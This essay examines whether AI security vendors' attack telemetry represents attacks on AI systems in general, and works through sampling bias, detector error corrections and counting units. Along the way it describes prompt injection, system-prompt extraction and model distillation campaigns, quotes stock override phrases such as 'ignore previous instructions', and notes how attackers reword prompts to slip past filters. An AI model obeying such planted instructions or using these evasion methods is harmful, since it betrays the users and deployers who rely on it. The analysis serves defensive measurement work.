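# Can one company's data on attacks against AI systems stand for the whole field?

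## What attack telemetry records, and what it is asked to represent

Attack telemetry is the record of suspected attacks that a product or service collects automatically while it runs. For AI systems, most of these records are held by vendors of security filters, which screen the text going into and out of other companies' AI applications, and by developers of large language models, which log customers' queries. Many of these companies publish figures. Lakera, a filter vendor, reported in its *Q4 2025 Agent Security Trends Report* that attempts to obtain an application's hidden instructions made up nearly 60% of the attacks it observed. A reader might apply that figure to attacks on AI in general. Statisticians call the full set of things that a claim is about its target population, which here is a set of attacks, systems or attackers. Whether Lakera's figure describes the target population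 depends on how attacks got into Lakera's records and on which population the reader has in mind.

### The attacks behind the counts

The developer of a banking chatbot writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that defines the bot's role and limits and that the customer can't see. The model receives one stream of text containing these instructions, followed by the customer's message and any documents or web pages the bot looks up. Because the model has no separate channels for instructions and data, an outsider's text can act as a command. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many of the weaknesses of such applications to this arrangement.

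In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the override into the system. Lakera published a mild-looking example, "Suppose you're testing the model's setup", which was an attempt to obtain the system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instruction in content that an AI system will read while working for somebody else, and the user is often the victim. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched web pages for planted instructions. On one site they found 359 pages containing an order to ignore all previous instructions and send the user to a different web address.

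Reports use the word "extraction" for two different attacks. System-prompt extraction is an attempt to make an AI application reveal the developer's hidden instructions. OWASP, a software-security non-profit, gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose system prompt states the daily transaction limit. The example appears in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in its well-known list of risks, which also warns developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret and says the harm comes from what they put in it. The attack can take very little effort. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries, such as a request to repeat every sentence in the conversation, recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some models and datasets.

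Model extraction, which developers also call a distillation attack, is an attempt to copy a model's abilities by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Gemini normally only summarizes. The breadth of the questions suggested an attempt to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English.

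NIST groups system prompt extraction and model extraction under "Information Extraction", and it defines model extraction as learning a model's architecture and parameters, which is slightly different from what Google means by the term. A bar labelled "extraction" in a vendor's chart could therefore refer to several things. The attacks also leave different traces. A single message can reveal an attempt to extract the system prompt, but each query used to copy a model may look like an ordinary question, with the attack detectable only as a pattern across thousands of queries.

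### From one attempt to a published percentage

Suppose a visitor types Lakera's example attack into a shop's chatbot. The attempt enters a published percentage only if the reporting company monitors that chatbot, its software logs the message, and its detector (the rule or classifier that decides which inputs are recorded as attacks) flags it. An analyst or a program must then sort it into a category, the counting method must keep it as a separate unit, and the company must choose to publish the count. Every step excludes some attempts, and the exclusions are rarely random.

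Few companies document these steps. One exception is *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for which the AI search company Perplexity and two universities collected real indirect injections. They started from web pages opened between September 2025 and September 2026 by a deployed browser agent, a program that reads and acts on pages for its user.

| Stage in Chen and colleagues' work | Pages left |
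|---|---|
| Pages that a classifier flagged or that matched a text pattern | 1,152,315 |
| After removal of duplicates | 1,092,957 |
| Pages that a panel of AI models judged to hold a real injection | 58,036 |
| After rewriting to remove private information | 48,092 |
| After checks that the injection appears in every page format | 33,561 |
| Published | 32,187 |

The table includes only pages that the agent's own detectors picked out, so it omits any injection they missed. A classifier flagged about 603,000 of the pages. The rest came from a sample of pages that matched one of 25 text patterns. The sample was capped at 3,000 pages a day, so once it reached that limit, further matches that day would not have increased that part of the total.

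Whether a detector catches an attack depends on how the attacker words it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which compared results across three academic test sets, reports that detectors based on text patterns catch nearly all attacks that use stock phrases like "ignore previous instructions" but well under half of those that read like a legitimate request. Records from such a detector will therefore make attackers look less sophisticated than they are.

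Detectors also flag harmless content. When Google scanned a public web archive for injections, many of its early matches were research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate of the general-purpose models, still flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged about two thirds or more. When real attacks are rare, error rates this high make most detections false alarms. If one page in 1,000 holds an injection, a detector that wrongly flags 14% of the others raises about 140 false alarms for each real injection it finds. Chen and colleagues therefore had three AI models vote twice on every candidate page and kept pages with at least four of the six votes, which removed almost 95% of the candidates. One company's raw detection count therefore measures something different from another company's checked count.

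A percentage depends as much on how attacks are sorted as on how they are detected. Chen and colleagues gave each attacked page one of 24 attack types, and system-prompt theft accounts for 1,181 of 38,675 pages, about 3% (the total includes 6,488 pages from an older test set). When they sorted the same pages by the attacker's goal, 6,887 of them, or 18%, fell under the broader category of exfiltration, or getting information out. Categories can also change over time. Invicti, a security vendor, notes that OWASP's 2026 list replaced "System Prompt Leakage" with "Hidden Context Exposure", which covers any hidden operating context. A company that follows OWASP's categories could report a larger share next year even if attackers' behavior stayed the same.

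Attack counts also depend on the unit. Forty rewordings of one request are forty prompts but perhaps one session, and the 100,000 prompts against Gemini are one campaign. In the *Lakera Bulletin*, a newsletter on the security company Check Point's user forum, Val passed on a count of more than 91,000 "attack sessions" against AI infrastructure, which cannot be added to a count of prompts. Chen and colleagues counted distinct pages, so a page that a thousand users opened counts the same as a page that one user opened.

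The collection lost another 45% of its pages between the panel's verdict and publication, mostly because pages failed privacy, plausibility or formatting checks. Those checks are sensible for a test set, but the published mix of attacks may differ from the mix the panel confirmed. Commercial reports are also selective; Lakera's covers 30 days.

Public incident databases may miss even more attacks than company telemetry does. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents for its latest list of risks. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten by raw incident counts, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports. OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection hard, so that few clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if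 practitioners overrated the danger, and we cannot tell from the count alone which explanation is right.

### Where the observers stand

A vantage point is the place from which someone observes attacks. The main ones are these:

- A filter vendor screens the traffic of its own customers; Lakera's product plugs into the gateways through which companies route their AI traffic, according to the talk *Lakera: Runtime Security for Agents at Scale*.
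- A model developer has the queries to its own models, to which Google Threat Intelligence Group, in its May 2026 report, adds the break-ins that its Mandiant consultants investigate and its own research.
- The operator of an AI agent, such as Perplexity, can record the pages that the agent opens for users.
- A web archive such as Common Crawl, a public collection of billions of pages, lets researchers look for planted instructions whether or not any AI system ever read them.
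- A single platform, for instance a hiring site, can search the documents that people upload to it.
- A decoy is a system that researchers put online in the hope that attackers will find it.
- A contest records the attempts of people whom the organizers invited to attack; anyone can join Gray Swan Arena, a large public one, according to the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*.

No single data source covers every attack. A web archive contains no trace of a model-copying campaign run through a developer's API (the interface other programs use to query the model). An injection on a page that no agent has opened will be in the archive but not in any filter logs.

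### Existence, share, trend and rate

Published figures support four kinds of claim, and each needs its own kind of evidence. All four of these sentences rest on real reports:

- Someone has tried to copy Gemini's reasoning with more than 100,000 prompts. (existence)
- Nearly 60% of attacks seek the system prompt. (share)
- Malicious injections on the web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. (trend)
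- About eight web pages in a million carry an injection. (rate)

One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of attack occurs, so the campaign is sufficient evidence whether or not Google's customers resemble anyone else's. In the same report, Google states that in 2025 it observed no direct attacks on frontier models by the advanced hacking groups it tracks. That finding covers only what Google could observe, so it doesn't show whether other developers were attacked.

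A sample can show what share of attacks are of a given type only if its mix of attacks resembles the mix in the target population. A bigger sample from the same source does not make the mix more representative. System-prompt extraction makes up nearly 60% of the attacks in Lakera's data but about 3% of those in Chen and colleagues' collection. Both figures can be accurate, because Chen and colleagues collected only text planted in web pages, whereas Lakera's records include what people type into chatbots. Calculating a share for all attacks would require knowing how many attacks of each type there are in the world, which neither source measures.

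A biased sample can still support a claim about a trend if the bias stays the same over time. Google's 32% figure comes from repeating one scan on successive versions of one archive, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. That is a fair basis for saying that malicious injections became more common on the kind of pages the archive holds. A filter vendor's total is harder to interpret because it can double when the vendor signs up new customers or updates its detector. Google Threat Intelligence Group also says distillation attacks have been rising over the past year, but it gives no series of counts that a reader could check.

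A rate needs a denominator, the total by which the count of attacks is divided. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, found 27,860 matches for known attack phrases, and confirmed 12,075 of them as injections, on 9,676 pages. That gives the eight pages in a million. A vendor that reports how many attacks it blocked, but not how many prompts it screened, has not given a rate. Chen and colleagues' panel confirmed 58,036 pages, or 5.3% of the candidates, but the candidates were already under suspicion, so 5.3% is not an ordinary user's chance of meeting an injection. The Common Crawl rate doesn't measure that chance either, because it counts every archived page equally and people visit some pages more than others.

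### What "the whole field" can mean

"The whole field" may mean all attempts, all attacked systems or all attackers. Two recurring texts in Khodayari and colleagues' data show how much the answer can depend on which is meant. One text, which asks an AI reader for a story, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts (a host is roughly a website). Another, which orders the AI to return a fixed phrase indefinitely, appears on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts. The second text is less common than the first by pages but about 500 times as common by hosts.

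Neither the page count nor the host count shows exactly how many people were responsible. Site operators placed about 81% of the injections that the team confirmed in Common Crawl. One operator can put the same text on thousands of pages with a single decision, so the host count is a better estimate for those injections. On a jobs board, many people may independently post injections on the same host, so the page count is closer.

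In a model developer's logs, a campaign's share of attacks can be very different from its share of attackers. If one campaign sends 100,000 prompts and 1,000 other people send one hostile prompt each, the campaign makes up 99% of the attempts and about 0.1% of the attackers. Lakera's figure of nearly 60% is also a share of attacks. The share of its customers who faced an attempt to extract their system prompt, and the share of attackers who were after a system prompt, could both be far from 60%.

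## How one vendor's sample can differ from the whole field

### Customers who aren't typical

Lakera's figure of nearly 60% describes attacks on the systems Lakera's customers run. If attackers want different things from different kinds of system, a vendor's figures will depend on which kinds its customers run, even if the vendor counts every attack correctly.

Take an invented field with two kinds of system, public chatbots and internal agents, each of which draws half of all attacks. Attempts to extract the system prompt make up 60% of the attacks on chatbots and 10% of the attacks on agents. The share for the whole field is then

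0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

A vendor that gets 90% of its attack records from chatbots sees something else:

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%

With more kinds of system, the sum still has one term for each kind, which is that kind's fraction of the recorded attacks multiplied by the share within it.

Survey statisticians correct this by reweighting. The vendor keeps the 60% and the 10%, which it measured, but replaces its own 90:10 split with the field's 50:50 split, which brings the answer back to 35%. An outsider can do the same only if the vendor publishes a share for each kind of system, not just the overall 55%.

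The field's split between attacks on chatbots and attacks on agents is hard to find. The weights are fractions of all attacks, so counting the companies that run each kind of system wouldn't supply them, because one popular chatbot may draw more attacks than a hundred internal agents. If we know only that chatbots draw between 20% and 80% of attacks, the reweighted share in the invented example could be anything from 20% to 50%. Siems and Münnich (2026), in *From case counts to probability sampling*, had the same difficulty when they simulated a year-long epidemic in two German districts. Adjusting the reported cases improved the estimates, but the errors grew when the population totals used for the adjustment were themselves estimates.

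Reweighting also works only if the vendor's customers are typical of their kind. Companies that pay for a security filter may keep more valuable things in their prompts than companies that don't, and attackers may know it. If the share is 60% for the vendor's chatbots but 40% across all chatbots, the reweighted figure is still 35%, while the true figure for the field is 25%.

Large errors can remain after a sample is weighted to match the population. Weighting by education, for example, can't correct for differences between graduates who answer a survey and graduates who don't. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys on COVID-19 vaccination with official counts of doses. One was the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, which had about 75,000 respondents per wave. The Bureau weighted the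 answers by age, sex, education, race and state, but by May 2021 the survey still overstated vaccination by 14 percentage points.

Even when the assumptions hold, reweighting makes the estimate less precise. In the invented example, attacks on agents make up a tenth of the vendor's records but get half the weight. By the statistician Leslie Kish's standard approximation, 10,000 records reweighted this way are about as informative as 3,600 records in the right proportions. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that this effective sample size reflects only the loss of precision, not any selection bias that remains. If the vendor has no agent customers, it has no records of attacks on agents to reweight.

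### Why a bigger sample doesn't help

A vendor that screens billions of prompts might hope that sheer size makes up for an odd set of customers. Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula that shows why it doesn't:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

- The error is the average in the sample minus the average in the population. To get a share, score each attack 1 if it seeks the system prompt and 0 if it doesn't; the average score is the share.
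- f is the fraction of the population that got into the sample. If the vendor recorded n of the field's N attacks, f = n/N.
- σ is the standard deviation of the scores in the population, which measures how much attacks differ from each other. For a share p it equals √(p(1 − p)).
- ρ is the correlation, across all attacks in the field, between an attack's score and whether the vendor recorded it (1 if yes, 0 if no). Meng calls it the data defect correlation.

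The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample, however it was collected. The error equals the covariance between score and recording, divided by f. That covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, σ for the scores and √(f(1 − f)) for the recording. Dividing by f gives the formula.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a vendor records 1% of all attacks, that ρ is 0.05, and that the true share is 35%. Then √(0.99/0.01) is 9.95 and σ is 0.48, so the error is about 0.24 and the vendor reports 59%. Someone who picked four attacks at random from the whole field would typically be wrong by about as much, since the standard error of a random sample of four is σ/√4, or 0.24. Meng calls four the effective sample size, and gives a simple approximation for it:

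effective size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1/ρ²

With f = 1% and ρ = 0.05, the formula gives 400/99, or about four. The number of records affects the result only through f, so the vendor's data would be worth about four randomly sampled attacks whether its 1% contained ten thousand attacks or ten billion. If the vendor recorded half of all attacks in the world with the same ρ, its data would be worth 400.

A correlation (ρ) of 0.05 is large when the sample is 1% of the population, though it sounds small, which is mostly why this result looks absurd at first. Meng calculates that ρ can't exceed about 0.10 for a sample of that size if the population is evenly split, so 0.05 is half the maximum. In the invented example, it means that the vendor records about 1.7% of all system-prompt attacks and 0.6% of the others, which isn't an unusual degree of selection. The vendor with 90% chatbots, whose data showed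 55% instead of the field's 35%, would have a ρ of 0.042 if it recorded 1% of the field, and its data would be about as informative as six randomly sampled attacks.

Much weaker selection than that can still make a large sample far less informative. Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for Trump voters in a large survey before the 2016 US election. In an evenly split population, that corresponds to recording 0.95% of one side and 1.05% of the other. Answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would then have been only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. A security vendor's sample is unlikely to be that even, since its customer list can leave out whole kinds of system.

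A large biased sample also looks more trustworthy than a small one. If the vendor's 59% came from a million records, the usual 95% margin of error would be 0.1 percentage points, and the true 35% would lie far outside it. Bradley and colleagues found that by May 2021 the Delphi-Facebook survey, which collected about 250,000 responses a week, overstated vaccination by 17 points, with margins of error too small to see on a chart. They estimated its effective sample size in April at less than 10. An Axios-Ipsos poll of about 1,000 carefully recruited people was off by at most about four points, and its margins of error contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

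The pattern appeared again in a poll of the 2024 US election. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) compares the poll's errors across states. In small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, the error in Trump's share was within the range expected by chance. In California and Texas, which had the biggest samples, it exceeded 10 standard deviations.

Meng's formula can't correct a vendor's figure, because ρ can't be calculated from the sample. The vendor's records include only the attacks it recorded, so they can't be compared with the ones it missed. Bradley and colleagues could calculate ρ because the government counted vaccine doses, and Meng could because election officials counted votes, but there is no official count of attacks on AI systems. An analyst can still try different values of ρ. With f = 1% and a true share of 35%, a ρ of 0.01 shifts the reported share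 by about 5 percentage points, and a ρ of 0.05 shifts it by about 24. Using the formula also requires assuming that every recorded attack is real and correctly classified.

### Detector errors and how to correct for them

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the fraction of attacks that it flags, and its specificity is the fraction of harmless inputs that it lets through. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens 100,000 prompts, 1% of which are attacks (all invented):

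| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| All prompts | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

The vendor would report that 1.89% of prompts are attacks, nearly twice the truth, and 52% of its flags would be false.

Epidemiologists have the same trouble with medical tests, and since 1978 they have had a correction, which carries the names of its authors, Rogan and Gladen. The flagged rate is the sum of the true flags and the false ones:

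flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the invented detector that is (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0089/0.89, which is exactly 1%.

The correction works here because the example gives the detector's exact accuracy. When attacks are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity makes the corrected rate very inaccurate. If the vendor assumes a specificity of 99.5%, the same 1.89% of flags gives a corrected rate of 1.55%. Assuming 98.5% gives 0.44%, and assuming 98% gives a negative number, because a detector that inaccurate should have produced more flags than the vendor saw.

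Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example from an HIV survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant women, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of that uncertainty arose because the estimate of the test's specificity came from just 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. A vendor can test its detector on far more than 32 harmless prompts, so sampling error needn't be this large.

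The harder requirement is that sensitivity and specificity carry over from the test to the place of use. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tried three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 real résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text meant to sway an AI screener. Their results imply these counts:

| Detector | Résumés flagged | Correct flags | Rate a user would report |
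|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 12 | 7 | 0.12% |
| PromptGuard | 11 | 5 | 0.11% |
| DataSentinel | about 9,700 | 87 | about 97% |

The true rate was 1%. PromptArmor found only 7% of the injections, mainly because it looks for explicit instructions and most of these résumés had none. If someone had measured its sensitivity at 90% on a test set full of stock attack phrases and used that number in the correction, the corrected rate would have been below 0.1%, and nothing in the calculation would have shown the error.

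Only 0.9% of the résumés DataSentinel flagged were attacks, slightly less than the 1% in the whole set, so a flag barely changed the chance that a résumé was an attack. When a detector performs like this, its sensitivity and specificity add up to almost 1. The correction divides by that sum minus 1, which is nearly zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes the result unstable.

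*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked deployed transaction agents' conversations for defects and caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. On one set of conversations it flagged none, which leaves no count to adjust for missed defects and gives very little indication of how many there were. If a judge this weak reported a defect in one case out of ten, the true rate would be roughly 29% to 56%. A vendor's report of almost no attacks of some type deserves the same caution, unless the vendor also says what share of such attacks its detector would have caught.

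*Beyond Pattern Matching* found that text-pattern detectors catch stock phrases more reliably than other wording, which can distort shares as well as rates. Suppose that attempts to extract the system prompt mostly use stock phrases, and a detector catches 95% of them but only 40% of other attacks. If these attempts make up 35% of all attacks, they will make up 56% of the detected ones. Even if the vendor's customers were perfectly representative, the published share would be about as wrong as in the customer-mix example.

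A vendor can combine the corrections for customer mix and for detector errors. Edwards and colleagues explain that if the detector is equally accurate everywhere, the analyst can reweight first and then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once. If its accuracy differs between groups such as chatbots and agents, the analyst needs a separate sensitivity and specificity for each. The single number for the whole product that a marketing page is likely to offer isn't enough.

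### What counts as one attack

Software can send the same attack thousands of times, so the unit of counting matters more for attacks on AI than it does for votes or vaccinations. Suppose one operator runs a script through 300 accounts and sends 9,000 attempts to extract the system prompt of a single customer's chatbot. Meanwhile 100 other people, each with one account, send ten attacks of other types, spread over 49 other customers. The share of system-prompt extraction in these invented records could be any of the following:

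| Unit | System-prompt extraction | All | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 9,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| Accounts | 300 | 400 | 75% |
| Customers | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Campaigns (one per operator) | 1 | 101 | 1% |

All four shares are correct. A company that wants to know how likely it is to face this attack should look at the share of customers, and an engineer planning a filter's capacity should look at the share of attempts. A headline of "90% of attacks" gives most readers the wrong idea of their own risk.

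A few sources can dominate a vendor's data. The *Lakera Bulletin*'s count of more than 91,000 attack sessions appears to come from GreyNoise, a security company that set up decoys posing as servers for AI models. Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of GreyNoise's 91,403 sessions within eleven days. All other addresses produced 10,934 sessions over the whole period, October 2025 to January 2026.

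For model extraction, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and three campaigns, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek's share of the problem depends on whether one counts campaigns or exchanges. It accounts for one of the three campaigns but only about 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounts for nearly 80% of them.

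Attempts are the easiest to count. To count campaigns, Anthropic had to group accounts by their internet addresses, payment methods, timing and other traces, and a mistake in that grouping can split one campaign into several or merge several into one. The company's own enforcement can inflate the number of accounts, which otherwise seem like a reasonable compromise. Anthropic reports that new accounts replace the ones it bans, so a stricter policy could raise the number of hostile accounts while the number of attackers stays the same.

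The unit also affects how certain a figure is. The usual margin of error treats every record as separate evidence, but 9,000 attempts from one script are closer to a single piece of evidence. If that operator had been inactive that week, the share by attempts would have dropped from 90% to zero. Recalculating a share without the largest source is a simple check, but outsiders can do it only when the publisher breaks down the count, as GreyNoise did.

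The same problem arose earlier in internet security. CERT/CC, a US center that collected reports of computer break-ins from 1988, published yearly totals of incidents. According to a footnote in its *CERT(sm) Coordination Center Statistics*, one incident might involve a single site or thousands, and might last more than a year. The center stopped publishing the totals in 2004 because, according to its notice (reposted by CDRinfo), automated attack tools had made attacks so common that the counts provided little information about the attacks' scope and impact.

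A correction for missed cases also has to use the same unit for the detector's sensitivity and the figure being corrected. *Catching One in Five* gives its estimate of 29% to 56% only as an order of magnitude, because the judge's sensitivity was a fraction of defect patterns and the flagged rate was a fraction of conversation turns. A vendor would create the same mismatch if it measured its detector's sensitivity per prompt and used that to correct a count of sessions. The detector has twenty chances to flag a session with twenty hostile prompts, so its sensitivity is usually higher per session than per prompt.

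### Rising counts without rising attacks

A vendor's total depends on how many customers it has, how much of their traffic its products screen, and how many attacks its detector catches. All of these tend to grow while a company is doing well. In the following invented example, each customer faces exactly 1,200 attacks in both years:

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 150 |
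| Attacks on each customer | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Attacks in traffic that the product screens, per customer | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Fraction that the detector catches | 60% | 80% |
| Attacks reported | 60,000 | 144,000 |

The vendor could announce that attacks rose by 140%. Part of the rise comes from new customers. Another part comes from a new product that scans documents and finds 200 attacks per customer that were already happening but went undetected. The rest comes from a better detector. Dividing by the number of customers corrects only for the new customers, so the count per customer still rises from 600 to 960.

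An attack type's share of a vendor's data can also change because the vendor's mix of customers changes. If the vendor whose records were 90% from chatbots signs up enough agent customers to reach an even split, system-prompt extraction falls from 55% to 35% of its attacks. The drop would look like a change in what attackers want, even though their behavior stayed the same.

CERT/CC received 21,756 incident reports in 2000 and 52,658 in 2001. Its analyst Chad Dougherty told Datamation that the increase was basically due to greater sensitivity and awareness of what constitutes an incident. Reports of prompt injection may be rising now for the same reason, since many security teams have only recently learned to recognize it.

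New categories have the same effect as new detectors. In the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, stolen or abused credentials accounted for 13% of break-ins, a smaller share than before. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Verizon attributed some of the decline to separating out pretexting, in which an attacker tricks somebody with a made-up story. Verizon told its readers about the change, but someone who saw only a chart of the two years would not know about it.

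Vendors could prevent much of this confusion by publishing how much activity they monitored alongside how many attacks they found, but in older parts of the security industry they mostly haven't. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) reviews 24 industry reports on attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic. The reports didn't compare attacks with overall traffic, so readers couldn't tell whether attacks had grown faster than the vendor's user base. The number of attacks can rise while the rate falls. On the hiring platform that Zhang and colleagues studied, the fraction of résumés with hidden injections fell from around 1.5% to about 1.0% over 17 months, but the estimated number of such résumés rose because more people were applying.

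### Attackers who learn to avoid the filter

Attackers try to mislead the vendor's detectors. If a filter blocks a message, the attacker can reword it until it gets through, and the vendor's logs then record it as harmless. The vendor's count of attacks can therefore fall while attackers are getting better.

Correcting for detector errors makes this worse if the vendor relies on an old test. Suppose the earlier detector, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, now misses half of the attacks it used to catch, so its sensitivity falls to 45%. If attacks still make up 1% of prompts, the flagged rate drops from 1.89% to 1.44%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the old sensitivity, then gives an attack rate of 0.49%, and the vendor would wrongly conclude that attacks had halved.

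Attackers' efforts to avoid detection are well documented for model extraction. Anthropic describes a single network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the queries it used for copying with unrelated customers' requests to make them harder to spot. Attackers may also avoid observers altogether. One explanation Hiesgen and colleagues consider for the differences between two monitoring systems is that some attackers leave known monitoring addresses off their target lists.

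A fall in the number of attacks a vendor detects doesn't necessarily mean that there are fewer attacks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the rate of injected résumés fell because applicants had grown more cautious about being caught. Cautious applicants might have stopped hiding text or found ways to hide it that the detector misses, and either would lower the detected rate. Attackers may also switch to companies with no filter, which makes the vendor's customers safer but not the field as a whole. The vendor's own logs can't distinguish these explanations, but a second, independent set of records would help, because the overlap between the two can be used to estimate what both missed.

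### When a biased source still shows a trend

A biased source can still show a trend if the bias is stable. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) made that case in *Big data, big problems* for the Delphi-Facebook survey, which they helped design and run. They accepted that the survey overstated vaccination, but its purpose was to detect changes quickly, which it could do even if its bias changed slowly.

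A survey can misstate how much something has changed even when the same kinds of people keep answering it. Reinhart and Tibshirani describe a simplified population of two equal groups, in which one group is half as likely as the other to get vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. If these ratios stay fixed, the survey's result is always 1.2 times the true rate. When 15% of people are vaccinated the survey gives 18%, and when 60% are vaccinated it gives 72%, so the error grows from 3 percentage points to 12 without any change in who answers. The survey correctly shows that vaccination has grown by a factor of four, but it puts the increase at 54 percentage points instead of 45.

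This partly reconciles the two sides. Bradley and colleagues had objected that the survey's error grew from a few points in January 2021 to 17 points in May, so even its estimate of the change was wrong. Reinhart and Tibshirani replied that a constant selection bias would produce this kind of growing error, and they showed that within most states the survey's figures rose along with the official ones. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of vaccinated people could only go up, and almost any two rising series will rank the dates in the same order. The survey's record on infections is better evidence, because infections rose and fell. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew somebody sick closely tracked official case rates.

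The same data can also be much better for comparing groups than for estimating how common something is overall. Bradley and colleagues estimated that a week of the survey's responses measured the national vaccination rate about as accurately as ten random responses would have. Reinhart and Tibshirani calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 responses to rank the states as accurately as the survey did in late March 2021. Likewise, if a vendor's detector works equally well in all its customers' industries, its records might be a fair guide to which of those industries face more of an attack, even if they are a poor guide to how common the attack is.

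A constant customer mix doesn't guarantee that a vendor's attack data will show even the direction of a trend correctly. The invented vendor has 90% chatbots and 10% agents, while in the field each draws half of the attacks. If system-prompt extraction falls from 60% to 55% of attacks on chatbots and rises from 10% to 30% of attacks on agents, its share across the whole field rises from 35% to 42.5%. In the vendor's records, its share falls from 55% to 52.5%, even though the vendor's customers, detector and categories all stayed the same. The vendor's figures reliably show the field's trend only if the change is similar across the kinds of system, or if the vendor publishes each kind separately.

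A vendor can make its trends easier to interpret by counting only customers present in both periods, running today's detector over last year's stored traffic, and keeping its categories and units fixed. Comparisons over short periods are safer because a customer base changes little in a week, although a detector can change overnight. If attacks on the same customers triple within a week under the same version of the detector, something outside the vendor has probably changed, though the cause may be one person with a new script.

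## Traffic seen by AI security filters: Lakera and Check Point

### How a filter collects data

Lakera sells a filter called Lakera Guard, which most customers use as an online service. When a customer's application receives a message or its agent takes a step, the application sends the text to the filter, which reports whether it detects a threat. The customer decides whether the application blocks the message or only logs it. Check Point, a larger security company, has since bought Lakera and now sells the filter as AI Guardrails.

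The vendor receives only the text that customers choose to send. Check Point's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* recommends sending the whole exchange in one request: the user's message, any documents the model read, and the model's answer. A customer that sends only chat messages adds no indirect injections to the records, even if its agent reads poisoned web pages every day. Other customers check the user's message before the model reads it and the full exchange afterwards, so one attack can produce two flagged requests. Customers can also submit stored documents and old conversations in bulk, so an attack may enter the records months after somebody wrote it.

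The service stores the prompts and answers it screens by default, but customers can turn storage off, according to Check Point's documentation page *AI Guardrails Dashboard*. Check Point's *Introduction to AI Agent Security* explains that customers who run the filter on their own servers write its logs to their own systems. Companies with the most sensitive data are probably the most likely to choose one of these options, so the vendor's statistics may not include attacks on them.

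In March 2025 Sam Watts, a product manager at Lakera, said the company's customers ranged from small start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, including global banks such as Citibank, and that it processed millions of interactions a day. Anyone can also open a free account, send up to 10,000 requests a month and try attacks on a test page. Check Point suggests that customers use separate projects if they want to compare testing with the live application. Some of the "attackers" in the records are therefore likely to be developers checking that the filter works. Asking a chatbot for its system prompt is an obvious first test.

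The filter looks for prompt attacks, leaks of personal data, offensive content, links to unapproved sites and agents that exceed their instructions. Check Point doesn't list model extraction. A filter in front of a shop's chatbot is unlikely to notice it anyway, because most extraction queries go straight to the model developer. Filter data can help answer questions about prompt injection and system-prompt extraction, but it provides almost no evidence about attempts to copy models.

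### The game in Lakera's data

Lakera describes the data behind its report *Q4 2025 AI Agent Security Trends* in two ways. In its article about the findings, Lakera says it examined 30 days of activity across applications protected by Lakera Guard and within Gandalf: Agent Breaker, an online hacking game, and calls this snapshot "narrow in scope". On the report's download page, it describes the data as production attack traffic observed by Lakera Guard and doesn't mention the game. The figure of nearly 60% appears on the download page, so a reader can't tell whether it includes attacks by players.

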